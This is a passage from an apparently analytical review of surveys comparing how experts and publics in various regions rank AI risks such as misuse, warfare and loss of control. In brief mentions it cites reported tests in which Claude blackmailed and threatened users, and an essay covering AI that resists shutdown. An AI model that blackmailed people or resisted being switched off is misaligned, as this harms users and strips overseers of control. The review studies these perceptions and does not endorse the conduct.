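Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, dates the fieldwork for *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) to early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. The peer-reviewed article came out in April 2026, so recent headlines about it describe opinions more than three years old.

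### Five questions about each scenario

The team took scenarios from expert workshops and earlier research, and checked that they covered the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. Some were close to existing technology, such as AI flying aircraft, and others came from science fiction. Each respondent saw 15 scenarios, chosen at random, and answered five questions about each:

- How likely is it within the next ten years? ("will not happen" to "will happen")
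- How great is the risk to you personally? ("low risk" to "high risk")
- How great is the risk to society? ("socially harmless" to "socially harmful")
- How useful would it be? ("useless" to "useful")
- If it came true, would that be good or bad overall? ("negative" to "positive")

Each scale had six points, so there was no neutral midpoint. The team converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100. They dropped the question about risk to society because the answers were so similar to those on personal risk, so all the risk scores below come from the personal question.

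AI destroying humanity got a likelihood score of −76, which means that the average answer was close to "will not happen". The score is not a probability. Someone who saw a 5% chance would probably have ticked the same end of the scale as someone who saw none, so this result doesn't contradict the 5% median that AI Impacts found. The question also covered only ten years, while AI Impacts' basic question had no time limit.

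### What the academics rated as risky

Brauner and colleagues publish every score but don't rank the scenarios by risk. Sorting the academics' scores gives this order:

| Rank | Scenario | Risk, academics | Risk, public | Likelihood, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminals misuse AI | 77.8 | 68.4 | 90.5 |
| 2 | AI knows everything about me | 74.4 | 60.8 | 34.6 |
| 3 | AI determines warfare | 72.0 | 66.4 | 39.8 |
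| 4 | AI writes news independently | 70.2 | 50.3 | 81.0 |
| 5 | AI controls what messages we receive | 65.0 | 56.4 | 65.0 |
| 6 | AI supervises our private life | 64.7 | 67.1 | 61.1 |
| 7 | AI prefers certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 | 66.7 |
| 8 | AI supervises our behaviour in public | 61.5 | 45.8 | 70.8 |
| 9 | AI can recreate itself | 60.0 | 51.8 | 12.0 |
| 18 | Humans can no longer control AI | 43.9 | 57.2 | −24.2 |
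| 23 | AI destroys humanity | 30.7 | 42.3 | −76.0 |

The exact order near the top means little because only about 25 academics rated each scenario. Even if we treat them as a random sample, each of their scores has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way, so criminal misuse and discrimination could easily swap places. The 47-point gap between criminal misuse and AI destroying humanity is harder to attribute to chance.

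It's less clear what the risk scores mean. The academics thought AI that writes news posed a greater risk to them personally than AI that destroys humanity, which would kill them all. They were presumably allowing for how unlikely they thought extinction was. The question on overall value should avoid this problem, because respondents had to assume that the scenario had come true. But the academics still rated criminal misuse as worse (−92.1) than the destruction of humanity (−80.8). The German public's answers are even harder to take at face value, because they rated AI supervising their private life as worse (−50.6) than the destruction of humanity (−43.4).

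One likely reason is that respondents answered quickly. They made 75 ratings in a survey that typically took under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements. The ranking is reasonable evidence of which ideas about AI made these academics uneasy, but poor evidence of how they would weigh extinction against fraud after careful thought.

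The academics thought it fairly likely that AI would be able to "optimize itself" within ten years (58.0) and rated this as positive overall (29.0), though many in the safety community see self-improvement as a route to losing control. The academics rated AI that "can recreate itself", by contrast, as negative overall (−30.7). The two phrases could describe similar systems, but respondents may have pictured routine tuning in the first case and a machine that copies itself in the second.

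### What separated the academics from the public

Averaged over all the scenarios, the academics expected more to happen, saw less risk and saw more benefit.

| Average score | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The academics' average rating for overall value was still slightly below zero, though less negative than the public's. These averages depend on the mix of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios in the list.

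The public and the academics expected different problems. The public thought humans were more likely than not to lose control of AI within ten years (a likelihood score of 18.1), while the academics thought this unlikely (−24.2). The academics thought AI was much more likely to favour certain groups of people (66.7) than the public did (13.0). They may have taken discrimination more seriously because people who work with AI know that systems can pick up prejudice from their training data.

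The team also tested how people weigh risks against benefits. They fitted an equation that predicts each person's average value score from their average risk and benefit scores:

- Academics: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two academics see the same benefit in AI but one gives it a risk score 50 points higher, the equation predicts that this person's value score will be about 10 points lower. For two members of the public, the predicted difference is 18 points. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does.

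However, when they compared scenarios instead of people in their appendix, the academics marked down riskier scenarios about as heavily as the public did (the effects of risk were −0.48 and −0.50, respectively). Petrova's statement that a high expectation of risk "barely moved the needle" for experts fits the first analysis but not this one.

The academics may have been calmer for reasons other than their expertise. They were younger than the public (a median age of 36.5, against 51) and more likely to be men (78%, against 48%), and the team's comparisons don't adjust for either difference. People who find AI frightening may also be less likely to choose a career in it.

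### Developers and privacy

*We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) draws on people closer to the building of commercial systems. The team, from the Technical University of Munich and Google, interviewed 25 AI developers between June and August 2024. The developers were spread across 12 European countries, apart from one who worked from India for a European company. The team recruited 17 of them through LinkedIn, after approaching more than 150 people there, and the other eight were personal contacts or referrals.

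The interviewers asked developers to name privacy risks in their own words, then to rank five categories of risk by urgency. The developers mostly disagreed on the order. They talked most about how companies store and manage data, models that memorise and leak personal information, and harmful uses such as deepfakes. Overall, they did not feel ready to deal with future privacy risks. Most knew of technical protections, but few had used any beyond common ones such as anonymisation.

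The interviewers asked only about privacy, so the interviews can't show that European developers worry about it more than about other risks, such as runaway AI. Privacy here also includes deepfakes, which many other surveys would count as misuse. Feeling unprepared for privacy work may not be specific to European developers, since Klymenko and colleagues cite an earlier study of North American companies in which many developers also felt ill-equipped for it.

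An older German project shows how much a survey's sponsors and purpose can determine its topics. *Blick in die Zukunft* ("A Look into the Future"; Engel, 2020) describes a Delphi survey of 297 people in science and politics in the city-state of Bremen, conducted from 25 November to 15 December 2019. Participants judged how realistic various scenarios for 2030 were. The eight topics included economic competitiveness, jobs, robot assistance and ethical rules for trustworthy AI, but none was specifically about catastrophe or crime. People can also find a scenario realistic without fearing it, so the survey is of little use for ranking risks.

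### Nine experts in Kyiv

Tsyganok, Holota and colleagues presented a small Ukrainian expert exercise at a Kyiv conference on information security in November 2023. The nine experts came from a research institute of the National Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Defence, a military academy and the company Infozahyst.

Each expert first listed the most serious threats from AI without seeing the others' lists, for a total of 46 entries. The organisers used AI tools to group similar entries. For each group, the experts then voted on the best wording or rejected the group entirely. They scored the eight remaining threats on a seven-point scale.

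| Threat | Total points (maximum 63) |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to take human life | 47 |
| Disinformation | 45 |
| Loss of human creativity through overreliance | 42 |
| Problems with employment | 38 |
| Threats to freedom from easier identification of people | 36 |
| Dangerous experiments by anyone, for example in genetics | 35 |
| Errors in forecasts and expert decisions | 34 |
| Military and industrial power shifting to countries with advanced AI | 31 |

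One expert could have reversed the top two places by changing a single score by three points. Loss of control is not on the list, which is unsurprising because the organisers say they focused more on what people do with AI than on AI escaping human control. Even so, one expert suggested that AI might stop obeying humans once it could plan and run its own experiments, and another view was that AI's ability to test its results in practice should have limits.

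It is unclear whether the war with Russia explains why the Ukrainian experts ranked lethal decisions first. There is no pre-war ranking to compare with theirs, and experts from a defence ministry and a military academy might give the same answer in peacetime. The German academics, whose country was not at war, ranked AI in warfare third out of 71. Much of the Ukrainian list could have come from experts in any country. Lost creativity and jobs scored higher than a shift in military power, even though many of the experts were defence specialists.

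A more recent Ukrainian publication, Pyshchulina's October 2025 essay for the Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv think tank, reviews dangers ranging from deepfakes to AI that resists being switched off. It draws heavily on foreign sources, and according to a footnote, ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated some passages. The essay contains no poll, so it shows which arguments were circulating in Ukraine but not how many practitioners accepted them.

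### Are Europeans more worried about rights than catastrophe?

Europeans have a reputation for worrying about privacy, bias and fundamental rights while Americans argue about extinction, and much of that reputation comes from law and politics. A 2025 paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, warns that AI without proper controls could harm data protection and other personal rights, and it presents the EU's AI Act as the answer. The paper also covers dangers beyond privacy, citing a news story about tests in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed and threatened users. Politicians may describe a wide range of dangers as threats to rights because the law already protects rights.

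The Aachen survey gives the reputation some support among practitioners. Three of the academics' top eight risks involve surveillance or personal data, and another is discrimination, while loss of control is well below them. But crime and war were also near the top, and the survey listed several versions of surveillance, which gave that worry more chances to appear there.

There is less evidence that this makes Europeans unusual. Respondents to the University College London and AI Impacts surveys also worried more about misuse than about runaway AI, and in the AI Impacts survey Europeans and North Americans gave the same median estimate of extinction risk. The reputation also doesn't fit the German public especially well, since they ranked loss of control eighth for risk, ten places higher than the academics did.

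The international samples may already contain better evidence. The London team reached more than 1,000 people working in the EU, and 76 members of the panel run by Saeri and colleagues were based in Europe. Breaking down the London survey responses by country would show whether researchers in France or Poland share the German academics' priorities.

German researchers also planned to ask directly about catastrophe. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* describes a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity. The federal research ministry funded the project for 2024 and 2025. The plan included a Delphi survey, followed by interviews with experts about the situation in Germany. The project's publication list includes a 2026 review of the assumptions behind existential-risk arguments, but no survey results.

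## What do researchers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America say about AI risk?

Nobody seems to have published a poll asking AI practitioners in Africa, South Asia or Latin America how likely a catastrophe is, or which AI threat worries them most. A few studies have asked them about narrower subjects such as fairness, ethics at work and job cuts. Most of what people quote as the African or Latin American view of AI risk comes from essays, webinars and policy papers by specialists in AI policy or safety.

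Neither Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine-learning gathering, nor Khipu, a similar gathering in Latin America, appears to have published a survey of its attendees' views on AI risk. The Indaba would have many people to survey, since its *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 988 people at the 2025 gathering and 6,000 at its local events across the continent.

International studies include few researchers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America. University College London's survey had 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, but most of them worked in China or India. In the Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues, 211 members gave a region, of whom two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

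### A review of other people's interviews

*A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, a 2024 conference paper by Brown, Larasati and colleagues at the Open University in Britain, is a literature review of what AI researchers, developers and other experts think about AI's general impact. The team searched Google Scholar for English-language papers from 2013 to June 2023 and kept 27 qualitative studies. Only four of the 27 drew on several world regions or focused on Asia and the Pacific. The rest covered wealthy countries or didn't describe their participants' backgrounds. A second search, aimed at under-represented countries, found only four more works.

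The team found nothing suitable from Central or South America. They had excluded studies of AI in a single field, such as health care or education, and they suspect that practitioners in poorer countries concentrate on specific problems in such fields. Their search may therefore have missed the research in which these practitioners had the most to say.

The available studies mainly find that practitioners nearly everywhere concentrate on whether their tools are legal, unbiased and trained on good data. Those in poorer countries seemed more aware of how wealth and political power determine who gains from AI and who suffers. This difference may well be real, but the evidence for it is a handful of interview studies, plus essays by scholars of colonialism or global inequality, who would naturally mention power more often than a programmer would in an interview.

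In one of the interview studies, Heng and colleagues questioned 16 people in government and business in Cambodia and Senegal. They found that foreign consultants and foreign governments were important in local AI in both countries. Participants in Senegal also complained that private companies held much of the data they needed. Heng and colleagues wanted to map who was involved in AI in each country, so foreign influence was likely to come up even if participants worried more about something else.

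Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 people in India, whom Brown and colleagues describe as AI researchers. Sambasivan's team concluded that the usual methods for making AI fair rely too heavily on Western law and philosophy. For example, a check designed for the United States might compare a system's mistakes by race but not by caste.

Of the studies in the review, Hautala and Ahlqvist's study of 26 practitioners in Finland and Singapore comes closest to discussing AGI. All but one expected AI to become as intelligent as a person eventually, though developers were less sure than managers about the timing. Some worried about inequality, the future of work and machines telling people what to do. Most doubted that regulation would work, because regulators know so much less than developers. Singapore is as rich as Finland, so these answers are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of Southeast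 Asia.

### Newer surveys in Brazil, Africa and India

Fragoso, Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 AI developers in Brazil from 28 May to 1 July 2025 for *Percepções e Desafios sobre Ética na Inteligência Artificial* ("Perceptions and Challenges Regarding Ethics in Artificial Intelligence"). They translated a questionnaire that an earlier team gave to 100 practitioners in various countries. It lists ethical principles adapted from Australian government guidance, and respondents say how hard each one is to follow at work.

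The Brazilian developers found transparency and explainability the hardest. The principle of protecting human, social and environmental wellbeing drew the most "no experience" answers. These results show where developers struggle, which may have little to do with what they fear, since a developer who can barely explain a model's decisions could still think the model harmless.

The Brazilians had mostly learned about AI ethics at university, while the workplace was the main source in the international study. Fragoso and colleagues treat this as a difference between the countries, and they also found less support from Brazilian employers. But they recruited their convenience sample partly through professors and technology students, so they probably reached more people with close ties to a university.

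*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 156 students and staff, mainly through university networks. About 58% were in Ghana, and the rest were in Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya (about eight people) and Zambia (about six). Students and staff tended to agree that AI would shape their field within five to ten years, but students took part in AI activities only occasionally. The survey was about teaching and preparation for work, and respondents who expected AI to transform their field may have either welcomed or feared the change.

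The most recent poll also had the narrowest question. In July 2026 Blind, an online community for employees, surveyed 1,552 professionals in India. ThePrint's *66% of AI workers in India expect job cuts* (2026) reports that 66% of those working in AI and machine learning expected layoffs or significant staff cuts within three to six months. People who fear for their jobs may be especially likely to use Blind and answer its poll. Companies also cut staff for many reasons, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of these workers blamed AI.

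### The African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 discussion paper, covers a much wider range of dangers. Its 25 authors argue as experts about what African countries should worry about, and they didn't poll other African researchers to see whether they agree. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, an account of a September 2025 webinar about the paper, lists the risks the paper identifies in three groups.

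| Group | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Threats to democracy and human rights, manipulation of public opinion, cybercrime and fraud, militarisation and loss of control |
| Malfunction | Models that work badly for local users, or are biased over race, gender, religion or politics |
| Systemic risks | Lost jobs and the environmental cost of AI |

Elections are the clearest case of malicious use. A faked recording of a candidate can spread by phone faster than journalists can check it, and do particular harm where politics already follows ethnic lines. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) give the example of Kenya's 2022 election, when altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tension. They also cite an OpenAI report on attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election.

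Models malfunction for African users partly because developers train them mainly on European and American data. A model trained on little text in a language may not learn its medical terms well, for instance, but may still produce a fluent translation that is wrong. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) describes cases reported by a UN scientific panel in which machine translation turned antibiotics into insecticides, a mistake that testing only in English would have missed.

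The systemic risks can arise even if no one abuses AI and no model fails. Automation could eliminate jobs, for example. Training and running large models can add to carbon emissions, and African countries are disproportionately exposed to the effects of climate change, though they host little of the AI industry.

The paper also warns about foreign companies extracting African data and about the continent's shortage of computing power. Dependence on foreign suppliers makes the other risks harder to manage. A health ministry that rents a foreign model may be unable to inspect it or retrain it on a local language. The ministry may also have no substitute if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the service.

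The profile lists loss of control under malicious use, alongside militarisation and abuse, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* lists it under malfunction. This grouping suggests that the 25 authors were thinking at least partly of what people do with AI, as well as of systems that escape control on their own. Because the paper includes loss of control, it does little to support the claim that African experts care only about everyday harms.

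### What young adults expect

A 2026 survey of young adults in ten countries found a more hopeful mood. The charity Restless Development ran it with academics from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge, whose account of the results appeared in Stuff, a South African technology publication. It covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in India, Nepal and eight African countries, with Britain added for comparison. (The total may include the British respondents.)

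More than 70% of respondents in the ten countries expected AI to improve their education and learning. Half expected it to improve their employment and economic opportunities within five years, though only 14% said they already earned income directly from AI tools. In each country, between 32% and 50% were concerned about AI's effect on their future income, so many must have been both hopeful and worried.

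The respondents were not AI practitioners, and they were probably not typical young people either. Two-thirds used AI every day, even though more than half in every African country surveyed except Nigeria said the cost of data limited their access. Young people who are rarely online presumably had less chance of taking part. The academics describe the respondents as more optimistic than their "Western peers", but Britain was the only Western country in the survey.

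The survey respondents' optimism is compatible with the African agenda paper's long list of dangers, because the two documents had different purposes. The paper argued for action on safety, while the survey asked people what AI might do for them. A student in Kampala could expect a chatbot to help with her exams and also agree with everything in the paper.

The specific complaints are quite similar. A Zimbabwean student pointed out that developers train AI on major world languages and not on Shona, and a Ugandan said that AI could barely spell in Luganda. Daily users worried most about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. People who used AI more often were more worried about it in general, perhaps because they had discovered its faults themselves, or because they had more education and followed the news more closely. Most respondents saw AI safety as more a matter of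 governance than of technology.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

People often say that researchers in poorer countries care about the harm AI does now, while the safety community worries about a catastrophe that may never come. Orembo, a policy researcher at Research ICT Africa and a member of the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, makes the best case for putting present harms first. She distinguishes what a model can do, such as deceive people or help make a weapon, from what happens when a particular institution uses it in a particular society.

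Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who can borrow. Someone who sells vegetables for cash has no payslips, so the system may turn her down however reliable she is. In a country with strong regulators and courts, she might be able to appeal. Elsewhere, the same model could exclude thousands of people without anyone noticing. It could do this even if it passed every test for dangerous capabilities, because those tests measure what the model can do, and the harm depends partly on the institutions around it.

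This is a strong argument for broader safety testing, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, and Orembo doesn't claim it does. She calls the worries about deception, weapons and loss of human control legitimate. She also describes the slow damage from everyday systems as "existential", using the word much more broadly than the safety community does. A researcher who uses the word this way might tell a pollster that AI poses an existential risk without thinking of extinction.

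Specialists in Latin America have made a related point. More than 30 experts in AI, public policy and ethics met at the British embassy in Mexico City in September 2025, and their main conclusion was that the region's risks don't lie in training models, according to PROSIC (2025), a programme at the University of Costa Rica. That makes sense for countries that mostly use AI from abroad, but it doesn't establish how much danger foreign AI poses to them. If a model trained in California helped someone start a pandemic, people in Lima would be in danger too.

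African governments fit the stereotype better than African researchers do. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements on AI that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with national strategies. Nearly all of them promoted AI as a route to economic development. When they discussed risk, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and gave little attention to the concentration of power or increasingly capable AI systems.

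One explanation is that safety is a luxury governments can't afford until they have dealt with hospitals, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this, but they object that disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm, so dealing with them isn't a luxury. They also object that technology companies and general optimism about AI influence what governments treat as urgent. Both objections seem right, although the first mainly concerns present harms and does less to explain why governments neglect long-term ones. Whatever the explanation, a minister's speech is poor evidence of what the country's AI researchers believe.

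Some African developers and researchers do work on catastrophic risks. At the September 2025 webinar, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI described an experiment in which he used an AI system without safeguards to design toxic substances. He concluded that such systems could help people with little expertise cause serious harm, and said, "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough". A design on a computer is a long way from a working weapon, but his worry is clearly about future mass harm. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, who argued for an approach to safety based on justice, agreed that nobody should neglect the danger. The host's summary of the webinar, *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Global Center on AI Governance, 2025), also lists misuse as an immediate risk, but stresses that AI safety covers more than fears of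 superintelligence.

Some people in Africa also specialise in loss of control. An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, helps run courses on alignment, failures of oversight and catastrophic risk. The organiser's post, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, argues that catastrophe needn't begin with a superintelligent machine. Where regulators are weak, officials might hand over more and more decisions to AI until nobody could meaningfully check them. The post says that Africans working on AI safety "can be counted on two hands", but after a reader listed several groups, the organiser acknowledged that more was going on than outsiders could see.

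One of those groups is the ILINA Program. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is the lead author of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* and is also affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Nigerian organiser posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Iluobe and Selvan thank people at an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their ideas. Their views show that concern about catastrophe isn't confined to Britain and the United States, but they are weaker evidence of what African researchers with no connection to the safety community believe.

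Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, disputed a similar stereotype in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a June 2026 podcast with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India. He rejected the claim that India's AI summit had abandoned safety and ignored the risks of the most advanced systems. Ravindran co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he had good reason to defend the summit, but he also knew what the group had discussed.

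### Who speaks for a continent?

Much of the African material comes from a small group of people, mostly at the Global Center on AI Governance and Research ICT Africa. The Center hosted the webinar on the African agenda paper, and two of the four speakers, Rachel Adams and Samuel Segun, work there. Timcke and Orembo work at Research ICT Africa. The paper, the account of the webinar and Orembo's article are therefore not fully independent sources. Most of the people involved are also policy researchers, although Akogo builds medical AI.

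Africa has 54 countries, and their governments disagree about AI risk. Iluobe and Selvan rate Morocco's public statements as cautious and highly attentive to safety, and Uganda's as enthusiastic with little attention to it. They left out some statements because of language and translation problems. English-language sources may miss more of what researchers say in French, Arabic or Portuguese. There is even less evidence from Latin America and South Asia, and one meeting in Mexico City or one professor in Madras can't represent a whole region.

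A short questionnaire at the next Indaba or Khipu could reach hundreds of practitioners who have never answered a survey question about AI catastrophe. Its designers would have to decide whom to include. At an Indian webinar in December 2025 on the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's survey, Sadhana Sanjay of the organisation IT for Change spoke about the need to broaden the category of "AI researcher". In countries that import most of their AI, a poll limited to people who publish on machine learning would leave out many of those who adapt foreign models for local clinics, banks and schools. These people may be the first to see the models fail.

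## Do cyber and military threats really outrank misalignment outside the English-speaking world?

Polls give reasonable support, at least for crime, to the claim that AI practitioners outside the English-speaking world, including in China and Russia, rank cyberattacks and military uses of AI above misalignment, meaning AI that pursues its own aims. People who compare national attitudes often also claim that practitioners in the United States and Britain rank these dangers the other way round, and that nationality explains the difference. Polls give almost no support to this reversed ranking, and nobody has properly tested whether nationality matters.

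### The evidence in favour

The best support for this ranking comes from Germany and Ukraine. The mostly German academics in the Aachen survey rated criminal misuse and AI in warfare well above loss of control, and the nine experts in Kyiv ranked lethal decisions by AI first. In Russia, fraud and data leaks topped the hh.ru poll of IT specialists, and the foresight report describes attacks on AI models in far more detail than any loss of control.

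People most often have China in mind, but Chinese polls support the claim less well. The students' extinction ranking compared misaligned AI with nuclear war in general, not with military AI. The most common worry in Zeng and Sun's survey was loss of control, contrary to the claim, even if the question invited that answer. No published Chinese poll seems to have asked practitioners to choose between cyberattack, war and misalignment.

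### Nineteen experts on malicious use

*Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Pashentsev, 2021) is weaker evidence than it looks. It surveyed only 19 experts in ten countries, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Vietnam but also Britain and the United States. The Russian Foundation for Basic Research and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences funded the work.

The experts wrote about people who use AI to do harm because Pashentsev asked only about that. All 13 questions contain the phrase "malicious use of artificial intelligence", which Pashentsev defines as intentional antisocial action. An AI system that ends up with the wrong goal by accident falls outside that definition, so experts who feared misalignment most had no question that covered it. Their answers therefore don't show that they worried more about misuse than misalignment.

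The survey is also a poor guide to views on cyber and military threats, because its subject was "psychological security", which concerns the manipulation of what people think and feel. The first published answer, from Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, is about "emotional AI" that reads people's moods from their words, faces, voices and bodies. Their worry is closer to surveillance than to hacking or war. Six of the 13 questions were about Northeast Asia.

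The choice of subject is some evidence of what the Russian and Vietnamese funders thought worth studying. But Pashentsev notes that officials in the United States, the European Union, India and China were also increasingly concerned about high-tech disinformation, so the funders' interest wasn't unique to their countries.

### American security professionals in 2026

In a recent survey, Americans who work on national security did not rank misalignment first, which suggests that nationality alone doesn't determine how people order these risks. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people to more than 70 questions. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026.

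The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals, and offered $150 to those who finished. All respondents were based in the United States, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Their expertise was mainly in technology policy, defence and diplomacy, whereas most other polls surveyed AI researchers. This was a convenience sample, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who already saw AI as an important issue.

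The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey and was a partner in the wider project. The think tank says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. Any influence would presumably have favoured worry about uncontrolled AI, so the ranking of threats is more convincing, but the results on loss of control should be treated with more caution.

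Respondents each picked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, with biological and cyber weapons as examples, made the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%. A question about threats to a nation naturally makes people think of its enemies, but this list, unlike Pashentsev's questions, included a way for humans to lose control.

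Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity experts, also answered an optional set of questions on cyber risk. Of these, 90% rated AI that helps find and exploit software flaws as a high or critical risk, and 57% expected AI to favour attackers over defenders in the near term. Nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Nearly half said regaining control would depend entirely on how the system was built.

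In the main survey, 96% of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the optional nuclear section, which also had 42 respondents, half were concerned about adding AI to nuclear command and control systems, and 21% were positive. The dangers they most often ranked in their top three were faulty or ambiguous recommendations from AI and people trusting a machine too readily when time is short. In their written answers, they feared an accidental war more than a deliberate attack. A pollster would probably classify these concerns as military threats, although they stem from unreliable AI and people's misplaced trust in it.

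The same problem affects the main survey's question about military AI. The top concern was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what human commanders could handle, which is both a military risk and a loss of control.

When asked directly, respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports this as "33% expected that scenario to occur", but a median of 33% means that half the respondents gave a probability at least that high.

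Most of the same group put the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years below 1%, so few can have thought that losing control would usually lead to extinction. Several described human oversight slowly eroding as officials hand over tasks, until nobody fully understands what the machines are doing. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. The security professionals may therefore have been more worried than AI researchers about losing control in some sense, but less worried about extinction.

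In a much-quoted result, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61% of respondents rated the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning more than ten million deaths by 2050, at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample.

The survey shows that Americans can also give the ranking that people attribute to Russia or China. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July stressed a different danger, though some of them may work outside the United States. Security officials spend their careers thinking about hostile states, while AI developers watch their own systems improve, and this probably affects which danger each group mentions first.

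### The MIT panel's five most severe risks

Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a panel of 272 specialists in AI risk, most of whom live in the West. That makes it a harder test of the idea that English-speaking experts put misalignment first. The study gives numbers by region but not for each of the 37 countries. Of the 211 members who named a region, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe and 17 in Asia. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics from Oxford and Tsinghua, and risk managers from large companies.

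For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming governments and companies take no new measures against them.

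| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five include weapons and cyberattacks but not misalignment. The experts also chose three top concerns from all 24 risks, whether or not they specialised in them, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. So a mostly Western panel of AI-risk specialists gave roughly the ranking that is supposedly typical outside the English-speaking world.

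In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, gives a reason for the high rating of cyberattacks. Modern infrastructure runs on software, and coding and hacking are among the skills at which AI is improving fastest. This argument applies equally inside and outside the English-speaking world.

The panel still gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm, higher than its figure for false information, which made the top five. Misalignment can have a lower average severity but a higher chance of catastrophe if people see it as either fairly harmless or disastrous. The measure also matters for cyberattacks, because a wave of them could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone. A five-year limit probably also favours threats that already exist over those that depend on more capable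 AI.

Each risk also had a different group of raters. Only 84 experts said they knew enough to rate weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 125 for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The data are public, but splitting them by region wouldn't settle the question of nationality. If Asian members were as likely as the rest to say they knew enough about weapons and cyberattacks, only about seven of them rated that risk.

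The biggest difficulty is how broadly the panel defines the top-ranked risk, dangerous capabilities. The definition includes deception, hacking, weapons design and the ability of an AI system to spread copies of itself, and it covers harm from criminals, misaligned systems and plain failures. People can therefore cite the ranking as evidence that experts fear misuse most or that they fear runaway AI.

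### How large is the cyber and military worry?

In University College London's 2024 survey, the share of respondents most worried about cyber or military threats depends heavily on what counts as one. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents who named a country worked outside the United States and Britain. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 10.6% mentioned malicious use. Only 1.2% mentioned security risks that AI creates or exposes, and 0.2%, about seven people, mentioned geopolitics.

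Security and geopolitics together come to about 1.4%, against 4.0% for alignment and control. On that narrow definition, cyber and military threats do not outrank misalignment, even in a mostly non-British, non-American sample. Adding malicious use raises their total to about 12%, which puts them ahead even if existential risk (3.4%) is counted with alignment and control.

At least part of the malicious use category belongs in the total. The London team defines malicious use as intentional harm by "members of the public or criminals", and its sample answer also mentions armed forces. A researcher who feared that a gang would use AI to hack a hospital could easily have been counted there instead of under security. But the category must also include many people who were thinking of fake videos or of no particular crime, so the full 10.6% can't be counted as worry about cyberattacks.

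Respondents picked cybercrime much more often when they saw it on a list, where it ranked in the top three. Many evidently consider cybercrime a serious harm but not their main worry. The low figure for geopolitics doesn't mean they were comfortable with military AI, since they were much less enthusiastic about government funding for it than for AI in health care or education.

### One word for safety and security

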